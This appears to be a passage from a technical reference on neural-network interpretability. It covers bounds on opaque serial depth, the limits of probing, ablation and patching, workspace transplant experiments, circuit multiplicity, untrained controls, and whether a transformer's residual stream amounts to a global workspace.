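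For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model considered, the upper bound for a text of $T$ tokens is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ operations, so doubling the text adds only eight. At full length the bound is 4,490, and for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, it is 11,662. These are single arithmetic operations, so the number of steps that people would call reasoning is far smaller.

How fast this bound grows depends heavily on the architecture. With $L$ layers and vectors of length $D$, it grows like $L(\log T + \log D)$ for a transformer and like $(L+T)\log D$ for a recurrent network. The recurrent network can take another hidden step at every token, so for long texts its bound grows in proportion to their length. If a system has a lasting memory that people can't read, there is no upper bound, because the memory may hold the results of any amount of earlier computation.

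*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of this measure that people can determine before training from the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a model that produces text by revising drafts, calls opaque serial depth a function of the architecture. The architecture does determine the upper bounds that researchers calculate, but depth as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it also depends on the weights, because it is based on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the trained network. The blank transformer has the same calculated bound as a trained one, even though a very shallow circuit could replace it.

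These bounds also apply to planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely held conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a standard planning problem in which actions have uncertain outcomes. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan extensively in one pass. This is a reasonable argument against a model making long, complicated plans in one pass, but not against it choosing a word a few tokens ahead.

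### What a network can represent and what it learns

Other theorems show that a transformer can perform a task, but they establish only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. He, Fan and colleagues tested this with another set of 60 operations ($A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$), for which a fixed-depth solution exists at every length. Without written steps, their four-layer networks were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128 operations. The networks had learned the part of the answer that depends on how often each operation occurs, but did no better than chance on the part that depends on order.

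Training also fell short when the networks could write out results. He, Fan and colleagues trained some networks to write only every second result or fewer, so that each pass had to combine several instructions, and all of these networks stayed at chance. Four-layer networks had tracked about 30 instructions in one pass, so they should have been able to combine two or three, and the failure probably lies in what they learned.

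Conversely, a limit that applies to lists of every length may not matter for any list that people use. Merging a million instructions in pairs would take 20 rounds, and many language models have more than 20 layers. The theorem doesn't rule out weights that would let one of those models handle such a list in a single pass.

Actual models fall far short of that. He, Fan and colleagues described the original task to Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object and made them answer without writing anything first. No model was right more than 3 per cent of the time, even with only four rotations. The models did equally badly on a task that amounts to adding minutes on a clock, although the small transformers had learned to do it perfectly in one pass. Fixed depth can't explain these failures, because the sequences were short and the clock task has a known fixed-depth solution.

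## Testing what a trained network computes

When an architecture allows several computations, researchers have to experiment on the trained network to find out which one it performs. They can try to establish four things, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. A probe can read a property off the network's activations.
2. The network does worse when someone removes whatever carries that property.
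3. When someone changes what the carrier holds, the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.
4. The new content reaches the output by a known route.

Barez and colleagues recount that researchers did a lot of probing between 2016 and 2019, searching a layer's activations for information such as syntactic categories and sentence length. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, or even that the network learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on false positives, cites studies in which probes accurately recovered information from randomised embeddings.

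Removing a component, or ablation, tests whether the network depends on it. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents with a workspace of four memory slots, which feeds the part of the agent that chooses actions. Turning off the whole workspace made the study's measures of information access collapse. The agents clearly needed the workspace, but the same collapse would occur whether the slots held a memory that still needed interpreting or something close to a finished decision. Ablation can also miss a component the network uses, because other components may compensate for its loss.

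Patching tests what the carrier holds, but two hypotheses about what it holds may predict the same output after the patch. Even if only one hypothesis predicts that output, the content may have affected it through a different mechanism than the researchers proposed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also match claims to evidence. Observation supports claims about associations between components and behaviour, and intervention supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts. They think that without controlled supervision, researchers largely cannot verify what a model would have written on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody performed. Artificial data can help because researchers can work out the right answer for every altered case.

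### Three answers to one question

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) used artificial data of this kind to design a series of tests that starts with removal and ends with a known route. Suppose a network has two modules that exchange messages. The source has records of who is holding what, and the receiver has records of everyone's location. The network correctly answers the question "Where is the football?", but it fails when the channel between the modules is cut.

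Two computations fit these facts. In the first, which He and Wu call recombination, the message identifies only who has the football, and the receiver must look up that person's location in its own records. This is the computation that global workspace theory describes. In the second, which they call relay, the message already contains the location, and the receiver just passes it on.

To tell them apart, He and Wu transplant a message from another input, called the donor. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the network on the original input but replace the source's message with the one from the donor.

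- If the receiver ignores the message, the answer is still "room".
- If the receiver relays the donor's answer, the network says "kitchen".
- If the receiver combines the message, which names Bill, with its own memory of where Bill is, the answer is "hospital". He and Wu call this the hybrid answer.

An ordinary patching experiment would change only who holds the football, leaving Bill in the hospital in both inputs. Relay and recombination would then both give "hospital", so the experiment couldn't distinguish them. He and Wu checked their version on four small networks, each designed to allow only relay or only recombination. It identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

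### What the workspace models learned

He and Wu's main system, AFGW, is a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four recurrent modules. One module reads only records of who holds what, another reads only records of who is where, and the other two have no memory. The modules go through four rounds to produce each token. In each round, every module writes a packet of numbers, the packets compete for weight in a mixture, and all the modules receive that mixture before the next round. This broadcast is the only channel between modules, and the output stage cannot read it directly. He and Wu trained the models only on final answers, so the modules had to learn what to send.

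He and Wu trained four such models, which correctly answered 98 per cent of new questions that needed both memories. When they set every broadcast to zero, accuracy on these questions fell to between 21 and 27 per cent. The design guarantees some loss, because without a broadcast the answer can depend only on the question and the receiver's own memory. But the best possible guesses from that information would still be right 46 to 53 per cent of the time. The models had therefore come to depend on the workspace more than their design required.

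Transplanting a single packet produced the hybrid answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without intervention. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0 per cent of cases, so the receivers were combining the packet with their own memories.

He and Wu then tested how the message affects the receiver. A receiver finds a record in its memory by forming queries, vectors that it compares with the stored records. The message could change these queries, so that the receiver looks up Bill instead of Jeff, or it could act directly on the receiver's internal state. To separate these two effects, they combined the original or transplanted broadcast with the original or transplanted queries in the receiver's last round of reading. The table gives the share of hybrid answers.

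| | Original queries | Queries produced by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries restored the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, even though the transplanted message was still there. Installing only the new queries reproduced the transplant's output, also in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message therefore affected the output almost entirely by changing what the receiver looked up.

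Random changes to the queries of the same size did not have the same result as restoring them, and left 93 to 97 per cent of the transplant's effect in place. When another donor gave the football to a third person, Cara, the queries from that transplant produced the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases.

Global workspace theory also requires one broadcast to serve several processes. In a variant with three receivers, which had information on people's locations, colours and access rights, transplanting one packet made all three produce their own hybrid answers in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent without the transplant.

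### Same architecture, different use of the workspace

In the main models, the source had no direct access to anyone's location, which made relay unlikely. He and Wu therefore trained four models in which the source could read both memories and could have computed the whole answer alone. These models still recombined in about 97 per cent of cases.

Different training data changed this. He and Wu trained two more models with the same architecture, starting from the same partly trained network and using examples in the same order. In both models, the source could read both memories. For one model, they replaced the receiver's records of the answer with random ones on every training question that needed both memories, so only the source could work out the answer. They left the records intact when training the other model and when testing both.

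Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch moved both to the donor's answer every time. In the three-answer transplant, however, the model trained with random records relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the hybrid answer in all 512. Four more models, whose receivers had random records on only a quarter of these training questions, still relayed the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of the 512 cases.

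This is direct evidence that including a workspace in the design does not determine how the receiving modules use it. In another experiment, the receiving modules hardly used the workspace. He and Wu built a model that also had four modules, four rounds and a competitive broadcast, but one module could read all the records and the output stage could read the workspace directly. Two such models, trained on short stories about people moving and picking things up, answered every test question.

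When He and Wu zeroed the broadcast to the modules or replaced it with a donor's broadcast, none of the modules' 2,048 outputs changed. They then removed everything the modules received from the workspace, including a representation of the question, and 2,017 answers were still correct. The one module with access to the records had learned to do all the lookups itself. The workspace still had some use, since zeroing it at the output stage reduced the number of correct answers by 405, but it was not carrying information between modules. A diagram of this model shows several modules, a limited shared channel and a broadcast to all of them, so anyone assessing the model from the diagram would have concluded that it had a working workspace.

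Ablation can lead to the opposite mistake, suggesting that a workspace hardly matters when the model does use it. He and Wu gave two models a second channel between the memory readers and turned the workspace off for half of the training examples. The finished models used the workspace, since a transplanted packet moved 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. But they could manage without it, and lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when it was turned off.

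### A small test in an ordinary transformer

He and Wu also tried the content and route tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model from 2024. The model first wrote a name in answer to a question about who owned something. A later message listed locker codes for several people and asked for the code of the person the model had named. He and Wu replaced the model's internal representation of the name at an early layer with the one from a donor input.

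The transplant raised the number of hybrid answers, in which the model gave the current list's code for the donor's owner, from 12 to 71 of 128 cases. It changed 72 outputs in total. He and Wu applied the restoring and installing tests to where the model attended as it wrote the code, and both tests succeeded in 70 of those 72 cases. Random changes of matched size passed both tests in only 2 of the 72.

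This is much weaker evidence about workspaces than the AFGW results. He and Wu knew where to intervene because the model had written the name out as a word, whereas researchers would first have to find a workspace inside a forward pass. The transplant left 56 outputs unchanged. When He and Wu ablated the name's representation at every layer, the model still gave 69 correct answers, down from 100, so the information also reached the output by other routes. The test also had only one reader, so it provides little evidence about global broadcast. He and Wu suggest next applying their tests to workspace-like representations found in large models, such as the J-space.

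### When several circuits fit

With AFGW, He and Wu could list every path between the modules. Researchers who look for a circuit in an existing network can seldom do this, and the circuit they find may be one of many that pass the same tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both ways give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

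Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test each match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy, and 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network scored 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

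As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

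These are still toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. The evidence from larger models is mixed.

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search found circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable, so much of the apparent variety did not reflect different computations.
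- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible, because one study varied the inputs and the other varied the method.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

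The results of circuit analysis also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs stay much the same from one input to the next but overlap heavily across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between inputs.

Some variation is real and does not come from an imperfect search. In a comparison of language models that differed only in their random seeds, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 influential heads in each model, so they could not have overlooked a smaller circuit within those heads.

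One reply is that nobody should expect a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as a simplified description of a circuit, and people can simplify the same circuit to different degrees. This is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations at a fixed level of simplification. A pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but a claim that a network plans is about how it produces its output, and another explanation that fits equally well may involve no planning.

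Some claims about a mechanism can be supported even when several explanations fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily. If all of them include a representation of a later word that affects the current word, researchers can say that the network plans, even if they don't know the exact circuit. Better interventions can also narrow the set of explanations, as He and Wu's three-answer transplant did for relay and recombination.

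### Maps that fit any algorithm

To test whether a network runs a given algorithm, researchers need a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on the map's complexity and under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs.

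One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The score is perfect, but the map has performed the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with the task of choosing between two names, described at the start of this reference. Their flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. The maps could also fit the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

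Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this result, but linear maps would miss any information that networks encode nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In their own experiments, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so the complexity of the map needed is some evidence of what the network has learned.

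*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the general approach. It accepts that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because the map would in principle let someone control the network. But it argues that such a claim can be true and still explain little. On this view, "the network implements a planning algorithm" could be true of almost any network, including an untrained one. To attribute planning to a particular network, one would still have to show that the algorithm explains its behaviour.

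### Dead salmon and untrained controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In standard analyses, activity in parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some results looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but a random network can still preserve differences between words, and those differences may be enough for a probe to work.

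Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations. Some false positives are harder to remove, because the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. To detect these, researchers use an untrained control, running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5 per cent, of giving a stronger result than all of 20 random networks.

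If untrained networks score as well as the trained one, the result comes from the architecture or the input, not learning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding of information-rich middle layers is more convincing because untrained networks lacked them. Other controls are narrower. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block, and testing a partly trained network can show when the result appeared during training.

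Untrained controls have also cast doubt on a popular way of finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few directions at a time from a long list. Researchers ask a language model to describe what activates each direction, and score the description by how well it predicts where the direction is active. A high score suggests the direction is an interpretable feature.

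In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder for interpretability. Random and trained networks had similar scores in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance when each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the features in random networks seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector.

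In the random networks, most autoencoder features responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The common scores missed this difference. Heap and colleagues also allow that the autoencoders may have worked correctly, since a random network performs a simple computation by preserving the structure of its input. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A good score therefore isn't enough to show that a network's features were learned.

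Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing the model's behaviour with their features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

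Patching avoids some of these problems because it acts on the network, but it can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose that all natural activations for some category lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

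Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods of intervening in real networks. Whether they matter depends on the claim. If a departure doesn't affect later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output. But an unnatural activation could also change the output exactly as the researchers predicted by switching on a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this possibility. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions work through such dormant pathways and so misrepresent the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. That is enough for steering a model, but not for attributing a workspace or a plan to it, because those attributions are claims about what the network does when nobody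 is intervening.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the difference between the two without making the intervention less accurate. They present it as a first step, since a smaller difference might still activate a dormant pathway.

He and Wu checked for this problem more directly. Their transplanted packets came from real runs, but the combination of packet and receiver was new, so they also gave each model the hybrid situation as an ordinary input, with Bill holding the football and in the hospital from the start. The answers matched those after the transplant in 2,021 of 2,048 cases, including cases where the model was wrong.

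## Whether the residual stream and attention already amount to a workspace

He and Wu added a workspace to their models. One could argue that the standard transformer design already contains something equivalent.

1. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream and every later layer can read it, so the stream broadcasts information.
2. The stream is narrower than all the layers that write to it put together, so it is a bottleneck.
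3. Attention selects what enters the stream, and the selection depends on what the stream already contains.
4. A channel of limited capacity that broadcasts selected information is a global workspace.
5. So every transformer has a global workspace.

If the residual stream and attention already amount to a workspace, then every transformer has one, including a transformer with random weights that produces gibberish. Global workspace theory describes something that happens to information, so an unused channel is not a workspace, though a defender might say that the untrained network has one with nothing useful in it yet. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache likewise call conscious processing a function. They also write that the separation between modules and a workspace is absent from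 a language model's initial architecture and appears with training.

### The 2023 verdict on transformers

Butlin and colleagues considered the architectural argument in 2023 and found the case that transformers meet any of the four workspace conditions fairly weak. They doubted that the stream is a bottleneck, because it is as wide as the input embedding. Their main objection was that transformers lack recurrence. A workspace exchanges information with its modules in both directions, whereas what a transformer component writes to the stream affects only later components.

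They see a problem with either way of defining the modules. If each attention head is a module, a head in layer 20 can send information to layer 21 and beyond but never to layer 3, so the broadcast isn't global. If a module can extend over many layers, for example an arithmetic module with heads in layers 3, 12 and 20, its heads communicate through the stream. The stream is then part of the module, and there is no separate workspace for the module to send information to.

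One reply is that depth can stand in for time. Dehaene and Naccache mention that several researchers have compared a transformer's successive layers to the steps of a recurrent network. The unfolding argument, discussed earlier, lends this some support, since a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps has an exact feedforward copy. But the copy is exact because it repeats the same units at every step. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, and nothing in the design makes layer 20 contain a later version of a module in layer 3. Training might produce such repetition, but then the reply depends on what the network learned. Universal Transformers, a variant, build in the repetition by using the same weights at every layer.

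Another reply is that the model's output returns to it as input, but this carries very little information back to the first layer. When the model processes the next token, attention in layer 21 can read what layer 20 wrote at earlier positions, but layer 3 can't. Layer 20's work reaches the early layers only through its influence on which token the model produced.

The objection from recurrence is therefore correct about the wiring, but it doesn't establish that a workspace needs that wiring, and some of the same researchers now give the wiring less weight. In their part of the 2026 commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues agree that many of the theory's architectural requirements may be specific to humans, and say they are not particularly concerned about whether language models meet all of them. Their remaining doubts are mostly about how a trained model's representations work together,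 which a diagram of the architecture can't show.

### Readable information that nothing reads

The first premise relies on a description of the residual stream that became popular in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues presented the stream as a communication channel. They had studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. The description spread to much larger models, and Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, still present it as the field's settled interpretation. It describes well what the design permits, but "channel" implies less than "broadcast".

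A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and the matrix determines which directions in the stream affect the layer. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and a head adds (0, 0, 5) to it. A neuron in a later MLP with input weights (1, 1, 0) computes $1\times0 + 1\times0 + 0\times5 = 0$, so the head's output has no effect on it. A second neuron has the same access to the stream, but its input weights are (0, 0, 1), so it receives 5.

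More generally, if an earlier component writes with the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ describes the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They are zero when the later component reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

The stream can therefore carry private messages. Attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and a stream 4,096 numbers wide has room for 64 separate 64-dimensional subspaces. Two components could use one of these subspaces without any other component reading it. If all the communication in a network worked this way, the stream would carry messages between pairs of components instead of broadcasting them to every component, and the architecture would be exactly the same.

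Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly the attention heads in the second layer of a small trained model read from those in the first. Most pairs were much less strongly connected than random matrices of the same shape would be. The main exception was one first-layer head that several second-layer heads read from. They later corrected a software error in their diagram of these measurements, so the exact pattern is less certain than the general point. Random reading and writing directions overlap a little almost everywhere, so in a sense an untrained network broadcasts more widely than a trained one, and training partly consists of stopping components from reading what they don't need.

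Later components may also erase what a component writes to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed some neurons and heads that seemed to read information and write its negative, which would clear space in the stream, but their evidence was only preliminary. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, identified specific components that write information and others that remove it after the early layers have used it. Direct logit attribution, a common method, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to calculate how much it contributes to the score of each possible next token. If a later layer erases that output, the method still counts a contribution that never reaches the end of the network.

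### Information in the stream that a model can't report

Even when some component reads a message, the rest of the model may be unable to use it. Global workspace theory ties the workspace to flexible use, and in humans the usual sign of flexible use is the ability to report the information. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They showed the model ten sentences and added a concept's direction to the residual stream at the tokens of one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence contained the injected thought. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

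When Hahami and colleagues added the direction at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time. At layer 4 its best result was about 65 per cent, and beyond layer 8 it did no better than chance. Attention heads still responded to the added direction at every layer the researchers tried. Their explanation for the failure is that later computation tends to push the stream back towards its normal course, so a late disturbance fades before the model has done enough processing to report on it.

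In a simpler version of the experiment, the injected direction changed the model's output without the model having any access to the fact that it was there. When Hahami and colleagues asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, its access seemed much better, with an adjusted accuracy of 97.3 per cent for strong injections at the first layer. But the same injections also made the model more likely to answer yes when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all the layers and strengths tested, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999.

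These disturbances were artificial, and a model might report its ordinary representations more easily. The experiment nevertheless shows that information can be in the stream and affect attention, and even the answer, without the model being able to report it. If everything in the stream were in a workspace, the late injections would have been in it too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study to which the 2026 commentaries respond, makes a similar distinction. It describes the stream as a shared memory but identifies only a small part of its contents as workspace-like. Some attention heads carry this part more faithfully than other information.

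### The width of the stream

The second premise has some truth in it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it. They therefore expected space in the stream to be in high demand, which would also explain why some components erase information from it.

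But limited space alone does not create the bottleneck that the theory describes, in which candidates compete and only a little information gets through. The stream can store many features at once as overlapping directions, as long as only a few are strongly active. Each position also has its own stream, so with 10,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, one layer holds about 41 million numbers. Later positions can look up the vector at any earlier position, and as Dehaene and Naccache observe, tokens from far back in a text are as available to attention as recent ones. By contrast, people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory.

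The contrast is clearest in a transformer with a deliberately added workspace. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced direct attention between positions with a small set of shared memory slots, through which the positions exchange information in two steps at each layer.

1. **Writing.** Each slot forms a query from its current contents, and each position offers a key and a value. The positions compete for weight in the update to the slots. In one version, only a fixed number of positions with the highest scores may write at all.
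2. **Broadcast.** Every position then reads from the same updated slots and changes its own vector accordingly.

In an ordinary transformer without masking, 1,000 positions make a million pairwise comparisons in each head. With a shared workspace of eight slots, writing takes 8,000 comparisons and reading takes another 8,000. The number is lower because information can pass between positions only through the slots, a restriction that an ordinary transformer doesn't have. Goyal and colleagues present the shared workspace as an alternative to pairwise attention, which they would have had little reason to do if pairwise attention already worked like one.

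Butlin and colleagues questioned whether positions in a text count as specialised modules in this design, since they all contribute to the task in much the same way. Researchers have continued to add workspaces of this kind. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions a recent one, the Global Key-Value Workspace, built into already trained language models.

### What attention selects

The third premise, that attention selects what enters the stream, is wrong about much of what the stream contains. MLPs also write to it, and they don't compete with attention heads or with one another, since each component adds its output. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads within a layer work independently, so one head moving information doesn't prevent another from moving something else.

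Selection does take place inside each head, between positions. Let $x_i$ be the stream vector that the head reads at position $i$, and let $d_k$ be the number of entries in a key. The head computes

$$A_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Qx_i)^{\top}(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_Vx_j.$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The first formula contains only the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. They form what Elhage and colleagues call the query-key circuit, which determines where to look. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, form the value-output circuit, which determines what to copy.

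Suppose a head can attend to three positions, and their scores after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ are 0, 0 and 3. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives 1, 1 and about 20.1, and divides each result by their total of 22.1. The attention weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the head draws almost entirely on the third position. If the query matrix were set to zero and the rest of the head left unchanged, every score would be 0 and each position would get a weight of one third. The rule for turning vectors into weights is the same in both cases, so the preference for the third position must come from the learned matrices and the text.

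Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, describe the same arrangement in another way. In their reconstruction, results that the network computes from the current prompt act as the weights of other small networks. The number of these temporary weights grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the number of permanent weights stays constant. This capacity to change routing belongs to the architecture, so even a transformer with random weights routes information differently for different texts, though in ways that serve no purpose. Finding selection that depends on the system's state is therefore weak evidence that a transformer can use a workspace to call on one module after another.

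### Looking and copying in trained heads

The two circuits within a head are separate enough to cause a peculiar kind of error. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that helped complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From "in" or "at", such a head attends back to "keep" and raises the scores of possible endings. Which endings it raises depends only on the word it attends to, which is "keep" in both phrases. The head therefore raises both "mind" and "bay" each time, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

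Elhage and colleagues also checked what the value-output circuits had learned to do. If a head copies, attending to a token should raise the score of that token or similar ones. One sign of this is that the circuit's matrix has mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens increase their own scores. Random matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, so they serve as an untrained control. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do a significant amount of copying. They caution that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token, but they reached the same view by inspecting the heads directly.

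The induction heads described earlier combine looking and copying across two layers. For example, a model might receive the text "Vera Holm signed the letter, and Vera", with each name as a single token.

1. At "Holm", a head in an early layer looks one position back and adds a copy of "Vera" to the stream.
2. At the second "Vera", a head in a later layer forms a query from the current token.
3. This head computes the key at "Holm" partly from the copy that the earlier head left there. The key therefore indicates that "Vera" came just before, and it matches the query.
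4. The later head looks at "Holm", copies it and raises its score as the next token.

Induction heads depend partly on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers, because the later head needs keys that already contain information about the preceding token. But each step also requires particular weights. The early head has to attend one position back, the later head's query-key circuit has to match identical tokens, and its value-output circuit has to copy the token it attends to. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined scored highly on both matching and copying. They also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together would not have helped.

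Even with fixed weights, the route depends on the text. If the letter had come from Vera Lund, the same head would attend to "Lund". If "Vera" had not appeared before, the head would attend mostly to the first token and add very little.

Induction heads show that components can communicate through the residual stream without broadcasting to the whole network. An early head writes information that specific later heads use, and the circuit works equally well if the rest of the network never reads it.

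### Retrieving one item from a list

Larger models can use several kinds of routing at once to answer a single question. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier work had suggested that a model finds the relevant pair's position in the list, such as second, and retrieves the answer from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that models also used two other methods. In the lexical method, the model looks for the pair that contains "pie". In what they call the reflexive method, it uses a direct pointer to the answer that it has already retrieved.

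They distinguished these methods with a form of activation patching. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream vector at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the original text, just before the model retrieved the answer.

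| What the copied vector tells the model to find | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair with Ann in it | ale |
| The item "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that changes the answer | tea |

With 20 pairs in the list, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal was blurred across neighbouring pairs, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive methods. A simple model that combined all three methods reached 95 per cent agreement with the language models' next-token predictions. The pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

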